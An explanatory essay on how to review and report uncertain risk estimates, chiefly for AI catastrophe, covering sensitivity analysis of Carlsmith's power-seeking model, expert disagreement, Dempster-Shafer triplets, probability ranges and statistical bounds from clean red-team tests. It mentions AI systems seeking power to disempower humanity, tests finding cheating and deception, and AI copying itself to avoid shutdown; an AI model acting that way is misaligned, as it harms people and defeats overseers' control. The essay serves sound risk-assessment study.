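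Changing one input at a time misses what happens when several are wrong together. In the earlier example of a disaster that needs three steps, an analyst who gives each step a probability of 0.1 and then raises one at a time to 0.9, keeping the other two at 0.1, never gets a risk above 0.9%. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the risk is 72.9%.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*, explain the problem geometrically. All possible combinations of inputs can be represented as a box with one dimension for each input. A one-at-a-time analysis that starts from the middle only tries combinations inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With six inputs, it fills 8% of the box, and with ten, it fills 0.25%.

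Variance-based sensitivity analysis moves all the inputs at once and asks how much of the variation in the result comes from each. Write Y for the result and Xᵢ for one input. The share due to that input alone, called its first-order Sobol' index after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the top part, fix the input at one value, average the result over all the other inputs, repeat for the input's other possible values, and see how much these averages vary. Complicated models need thousands of runs for this. If the result is a product of inputs whose errors are unrelated, the formula simplifies to

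Sᵢ = cᵢ² / [(1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²) … (1 + c₆²) − 1]

where cᵢ is the input's standard deviation divided by its average. Suppose each of Carlsmith's premises is equally likely to be ten points too high or too low, except the last, which can move only five points before reaching 100%. For a 40% premise, c is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and c² is 0.0625. The bottom of the fraction is about 0.205, so this premise accounts for 31% of the variance. The 80% premise accounts for 8%.

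These shares depend on the ranges the analyst chose. If we widen the range on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI systems' power-seeking would grow until humanity was disempowered, from ±10 points to ±30, that premise alone accounts for 73% of the variance. The calculation is exact, but it ranks only the uncertainties the analyst entered. It can't show whether the ranges were wide enough or whether a premise is missing.

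### Grading where the numbers came from

Two inputs can have the same range although one rests on measurements and the other on a hunch. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a notation to show the difference, which they set out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). They called it NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Carlsmith's original estimate might look like this:

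- Numeral: 5
- Unit: percentage chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070
- Spread: about 0.1 to 40, from his own low-end and high-end inputs
- Assessment: a rough personal estimate
- Pedigree: a product of six judgments, graded separately

Pedigree describes how a number was produced. Reviewers usually grade it from 0 to 4, with a written description for each grade. On one commonly used scale for evidence, 4 means a large set of direct measurements, 3 a small set, 2 data derived from a model or another indirect source, 1 an educated guess and 0 crude speculation. The grades below are based on the evidence available in 2026, and another reviewer could reasonably move several of them by a point.

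| Premise | Value | Share of variance | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become possible | 65% | 12% | 2 | Measured trends exist, but someone has to extend them for decades |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 8% | 3 | Companies already spend heavily on systems that act on their own |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 31% | 1 | Tests find cheating and deception but don't compare the difficulty of the two kinds of system |
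| Some cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 12% | 1 | No recorded incident is of this kind and size |
| Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 31% | 0 | No case and no tested theory |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 1% | None | Mostly a judgment about what matters |

The shares add up to a few percent less than 100% because the effect of changing one premise depends on the values of the others. A reader who sees only the 5% total cannot tell that the two premises that affect it most have two of the weakest grades, or that a better estimate of the incentives to build such systems would hardly improve it, even though that premise is one of the easiest to study.

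The grades are judgments too, but they are useful because someone can dispute each one, for example by producing a study that compares safe and unsafe systems. Averaging them into a single quality score would repeat the mistake of the consultant who averaged cyber risk, bias and privacy into a score of 3.0.

### Auditing the purpose as well as the numbers

A model can pass all these tests and still answer the wrong question. Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who helped develop variance-based methods, and several colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing to deal with this. Their paper, *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013), takes its title from a character in a novel by Alessandro Manzoni who objects when a priest uses Latin to put him off. The audit has seven rules. Put simply, and with the fault each would have caught in the Reactor Safety Study, they are:

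- Don't use mathematics to impress or silence people. The Executive Summary used uncertain calculations to reassure the public.
- Hunt for unstated assumptions. The study treated two reactors as a guide to 100.
- Check whether anyone has made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is. The factor of 5 was too small.
- Find the sensitive assumptions before your critics do. The choice of average changed the control-rod estimate 500-fold.
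- Make the model easy to follow. Lewis and colleagues called the report "inscrutable".
- Calculate the right thing, as well as calculating it correctly. The meteor comparison left out later cancers.
- Explore all the uncertain assumptions together. The study did not carry some of its largest uncertainties through to the final result.

The rules are broad enough that two auditors could apply them differently. But they lead auditors to ask who commissioned a model and why, which no Sobol' index measures. According to Wellock, officials had wanted to show that reactors were safe by comparing them with other dangers, so an auditor who knew this would have examined those comparisons first.

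### Rebuilding the model and asking several analysts

Rebuilding a calculation shows reviewers what a report's writers did, not just what they say they did. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin reworked a spreadsheet behind a famous claim that economies shrink slightly when public debt exceeds 90% of annual output. They got an average growth rate of 2.2% a year instead of the original −0.1%. A formula had left out five countries, but choices about which years to include and how to weight them also affected the result. For example, one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

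Politicians had been quoting the original result for three years. The AI 2027 forecast had public code, and a critic found a bug in it within only a couple of months.

Rerunning someone else's code reproduces its mistakes, so a reviewer learns more by building a new model from the written description. If the two models give different results, either the code has a fault or the description omits a decision. Rebuilding doesn't test the decisions that both models share, but an organiser can test those by giving several analysts the same question and data and letting each choose a method.

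In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of real red cards and asked whether football referees give more of them to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates ran from slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players (a ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. Since the data were the same, the differences came from the teams' choices, such as which other facts about the players to take into account.

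An organisation that had hired only one of these 29 teams would have received one estimate, with a margin of error that didn't cover the choices the other 28 teams made. AI risk models involve more such choices and have far less data to constrain them. For example, one person may estimate losses from AI-enabled fraud as criminals × attempts × success rate × average loss, and another may object that profitable fraud attracts more criminals and makes banks improve their defences. Changing the four inputs won't reveal this problem, because the formula leaves out how they affect one another.

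### Reviews of AI estimates

Open Philanthropy published reviews of Carlsmith's report by philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Many of the reviewers gave their own probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to Soares's figure of more than 77%, which is about four million times higher.

Someone who reached 0.00002% by giving all six premises the same probability would have given each about 8%. Soares's six-step version came to 69%, an average of about 94% per step. The two would disagree strongly about nearly every premise, so persuading one of them on a single premise would still leave an enormous gap between their totals.

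These reviews were valuable because Open Philanthropy published the disagreement, including estimates far from the one in the report. They are much less useful for estimating the risk itself, because the median reviewer's figure depends on whom the foundation invited, and estimates from reviewers who had read the same arguments are not independent evidence.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants spent about two months discussing the question and looking for events that would change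 their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other.

The groups were much closer when they looked further ahead. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Part of the dispute was therefore about timing, which a p(doom) for 2100 can't show. The collaboration did not settle which group was right, but it gave policymakers a better description of the dispute than the two medians alone. It had only 22 participants, so it is weak evidence of what worried people or sceptics in general think.

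### Putting numbers on confidence

Another way to assess a safety claim is to write out the argument for it, which engineers call a safety case, and attach a number to each part. For example, a safety case might argue that a train's brakes are safe because the design meets a standard, the tests succeeded and the maintenance plan is adequate. Several researchers have proposed formulas that combine a person's confidence in each piece of evidence into a confidence score for the conclusion. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, so a figure such as "93% confidence that the model is safe" may look attractive.

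Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They found that proposers seldom tested a technique with a controlled experiment or against past projects, and usually worked through one example in which the answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway then looked for and found cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should recommend these techniques for decisions about critical systems without further validation.

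Suppose a formula averages the confidence scores for ten pieces of evidence that a train is safe, nine at 99% and one at 0%. The average is 89%. If the failed piece is the only test of the brakes on a wet track, an engineer would reject the train. Multiplying the scores would give zero, but it would also lower the result when an engineer added a tenth, slightly uncertain piece of evidence that supported the other nine. A formula's success on one example is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next case.

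A company that adopts one of these scores has to defend both its judgments about the evidence and its formula for combining them. Graydon and Holloway did not show that a reliable formula is impossible. They also did not show that unscored arguments are sound, since a reviewer can be far too confident without writing a number down.

### What review costs and where it stops

The Lewis review took seven specialists about a year, with help from NRC staff, industry and critics who testified, but it did not produce a replacement for the factor of 5. The draft study had drawn more than 1,800 pages of comments, and Lewis and colleagues complained that serious criticism was lost among comments that showed neither expertise nor evidence of error. Some NRC staff had also become so defensive that they stood by the control-rod calculation long after they should have given it up.

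Modellers can save reviewers time by labelling each input "measured", "modelled" or "guessed" as they build the model. Each label takes a minute for the person who chose the input but may take a reviewer days. Carlsmith's model is small enough for anyone to check with a calculator, but rebuilding a large simulation may take weeks, so it makes sense mainly when a major decision depends on the result.

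More review would not have settled whether the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right. The interviewer on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but impossible to confirm by measurement. "That's exactly right," Lewis answered. The largest reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 100 a year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no melts in that time. One of the seven reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such calculation could give high confidence that the risk was far below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

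Later accidents provided some evidence. Three Mile Island came six months after the review, though at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year the chance of a melt in 300 reactor-years was 1.5%. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, on the website of an anti-nuclear group, cites a count by the physicist Thomas Cochran that puts severe accidents as high as 1 in 1,400 reactor-years, well above the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000. But the count depends on what qualifies as core damage, and the passage that reports it says experience is too limited for reliable predictions.

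We will never have a record of human extinctions to check estimates against. Someone who gives a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 and someone who gives 0.1% both expect next year to pass safely, the first with about 99.9% confidence. If it does, neither has much reason to change their mind. A reviewer can show that a 5% estimate contains a bug, a mislabelled guess or an arbitrary average, but even after the author fixes these, the reviewer can't show that 5% is closer to the truth than 0.1%.

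Reviewers can instead ask for earlier events on which the two people would disagree. The adversarial collaboration searched for questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best it found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

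## Ways to report uncertainty without a single probability

If nobody can show whether 5% or 0.1% is closer to the truth, a forecaster has good reason to report more than one number. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers don't have to add up to 100%, and whatever is left over represents ignorance.

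### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn takes the terms Belief and Plausibility from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning from incomplete evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. He writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, and Plausibility is C + I. The die has one star, two blanks and three unseen sides, so its triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The Belief in a star is therefore 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6.

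In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives the jury 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence about who did it. The Plausibility of his guilt is therefore 100%.

An expert who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe may mean [0.2, 0.8, 0] or [0.2, 0, 0.8], where the three numbers are the weights on catastrophe (C), no catastrophe (N) and ignorance. The first triplet fits an expert who has strong reasons to expect no catastrophe, and the second fits one who has no such reasons and is mostly ignorant. Only the expert can say which is meant, so it is useful to ask. An analyst who trusts the expert's judgment only 30% can multiply C and N by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance, which turns the first triplet into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

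Lohn uses triplets to show that a large disagreement about probability might not be a disagreement about the danger. His example is a sceptical group that put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group that put it at 25%. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same evidence for catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they have against it. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, since their reasons suggest they also saw different evidence for catastrophe.

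The example depends on Lohn's rule for calculating a probability, C divided by C + N, which leaves out the ignorance. If each group instead split its ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the sceptics would say 25% and the worried group 50%. The gap would shrink from 250-fold to twofold with no new evidence.

### Combining two experts

In Lohn's main example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. Suppose first that each expert assigns the remaining weight to ignorance. The combined evidence fails to support catastrophe only if both experts' evidence fails, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their combined Belief is therefore 32%, higher than either expert's, and the Plausibility is 100% because neither has offered evidence against catastrophe.

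If each expert puts all the remaining weight on no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where the experts' evidence points in opposite directions. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

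Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplet and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| How the analyst reads "15%" and "20%" | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
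| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two answers give a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, so the analyst's choices matter at least as much here as the choice between a mean and a median. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and warns that some results are paradoxical. For example, suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

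The triplets are therefore more useful for questioning experts than for combining their views. If one expert holds [0.2, 0.8, 0] and another holds [0.2, 0, 0.8], the difference is important for a minister to know, and merging the two triplets would hide it again.

### Lower and upper probabilities

A simpler approach is to keep every probability that the evidence allows. The smallest is called the lower probability and the largest the upper probability. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has one exact opinion. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red marble is exactly 30%, while drawing a yellow one has a lower probability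 of 0% and an upper probability of 70%.

Halpern also compares the two numbers to the prices at which a trader will buy and sell. Someone whose range is 1% to 30% would pay up to £1 for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, and would sell such a ticket for £30 or more. At prices in between, they would do neither.

Suppose a bank wants to know the chance that its new AI agent will leak customer records within a year. Last year 20 of the 2,000 companies using similar agents reported a leak, and others may have kept quiet, so the bank's analyst puts the risk at 1% or more. Auditors also searched ten of these companies, picked at random, for leaks and found none. If the risk were above 30%, ten clean audits would happen less than 3% of the time, so she reports a range of 1% to 30%.

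The bank can buy safeguards that would halve the risk. Halving a 1% risk saves £500,000 on average, and halving a 30% risk saves £15 million. A £200,000 safeguard is therefore worth buying anywhere in that range, and a £20 million one is not worth buying at any point in it. A £5 million safeguard is worth buying only if the risk is above 10%, so the analyst needs evidence about which side of 10% the risk is on rather than an exact figure.

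If she can't get that evidence, she can't decide from the range alone. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. The *Encyclopedia* answers that a person may have no basis for ranking two options, and a theory of belief should be able to show this. The bank still has to choose, and it might buy the safeguard because it would rather waste £5 million than risk losing £100 million. That would be a judgment about how cautious to be, which stating a risk of 12% would have hidden.

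Ranges can also lead to bad decisions when people make choices one at a time. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines being offered two bets on a coin that may be biased to any degree. One loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet alone could be good or bad, so it seems reasonable to refuse each one, but accepting both guarantees a £5 profit. Other philosophers have found decision rules that forbid refusing both, as Elga has acknowledged, although one such rule has odd consequences in other cases. A bank can mostly avoid the problem by considering its safeguards together.

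### What clean tests support

If an AI model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

When an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule for more than 30 trials, to remind surgeons that a series of operations without complications doesn't mean there is no risk. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance would also depend on what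 people knew before the test.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that more trials without a failure can reduce the upper limit on the failure rate but can't raise the lower limit above zero. The range after 300 such trials is therefore 0% to 1%. If a million people then use the model once each, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates upper confidence limits on the rate of harmful answers when evaluators try to provoke them and get none. The limit is 0.57% after 520 prompts and 0.14% after 2,100. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a test with 100,000 prompts would still miss it 37% of the time. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should say that clean tests can't show the model is safe, and rely on other evidence.

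These limits assume independent trials, but test writers often make many prompts from a few templates. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%. Reports can also leave it unclear whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell from the report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

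The main limitation is that the figure applies only to prompts like those in the test, and attackers don't pick prompts at random from the developer's list. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the tests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the tests may still resemble real attacks.

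What a clean test record shows about risk also depends on how often the system will try. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps in order. Testers start it ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its risk of completing all four steps is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, but the tests don't check this.

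Cautious limits can also distort later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several 3/n limits makes the result more pessimistic than any one of them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar point and advises analysts to be "candid" instead of "conservative". Suppose a bank must choose between a model with no failures in 60 trials and one with 90 failures in 3,000. The limit for the first is 5% (3/60), and the second fails about 3% of the time. If the bank compares these figures, it will choose the second, which may be better tested without being safer.

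### Putting the conditions in the same sentence

Caveats are most easily separated from a figure when they are in another paragraph. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, tells its staff to state clearly what a probability refers to, and to give the range if it refers to a numerical estimate. Staff can also name the method behind the figure, such as a model or expert judgment. EFSA's definition of uncertainty includes limits on knowledge at the time of an assessment, so it makes sense to date the figure too.

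Take the engineer who put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 5%, and suppose that he meant an event that kills at least a million people. A bad version of his claim is:

> Experts say there is a 5.3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

A good version is:

> In October 2026 one engineer guessed that AI has a 1% to 15% chance of killing at least a million people by October 2036 if developers don't slow down. The engineer had no past cases or model to go on.

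The good version gives the range, the kind of source, the date and the condition, and it defines "catastrophe". Readers can see that the guess is three years old if they find it in 2029, and that it doesn't apply if they expect a slowdown. It leaves out the 5%, so nobody can quote the middle of the range without calculating it. A headline could still read "One engineer's guess: 1% to 15% risk of AI catastrophe by 2036 without a slowdown".

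If a figure depends heavily on a condition, it is better to publish one figure for each case. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked its panel about slow and rapid AI progress separately. Sometimes it is right to give no figure. EFSA's guidance on communicating uncertainty lists eight ways to express it, including calling the assessment inconclusive.

### Objections to ranges

A range may be no better than a single guess if its author gives no reasons for the two ends, since an engineer who can invent 5% can also invent 1% and 15%. The bank's analyst could defend one end of her range with reported leaks and the other with audits, and someone could challenge either. Thinking harder would not have given her a single number. Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection can't make up for missing information. Small errors in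 the ends also matter less than they seem to. If the bank's decision changes at 10%, it makes no difference whether the lower end is 1% or 2%.

The width of a range isn't a reliable measure of ignorance either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a range can be narrow for reasons other than plentiful evidence. A range can also be too wide to be useful, so analysts have to rule out some probabilities before they can learn from evidence. Someone who starts with 0% to 100% will still have 0% to 100% after any ordinary amount of evidence, because the range includes starting probabilities of 0% and 100%, which evidence can't change.

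Plausibility is especially easy to misuse because it is high for almost anything people know little about. The expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence of an AI catastrophe, yet gives it a Plausibility of 99.7%, which a campaigner could put in a headline. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy and seems to see this as a possible benefit. But a high Plausibility would be a bad reason to act, because it would fall if people learned that the danger was small and stay high if they learned nothing. Anyone who publishes Plausibility should also publish Belief.

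Lohn also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He argues, however, that they describe the state of the evidence better.

Experiments suggest that numerical ranges reduce readers' trust in a writer only slightly, so fear of losing readers is a poor reason to leave them out. Later writers may still shorten a range, for example by quoting "between 1% and 15%" as "15%", but anyone who finds the original can see what was cut. If the engineer had published only "5%", readers couldn't recover the range this way.
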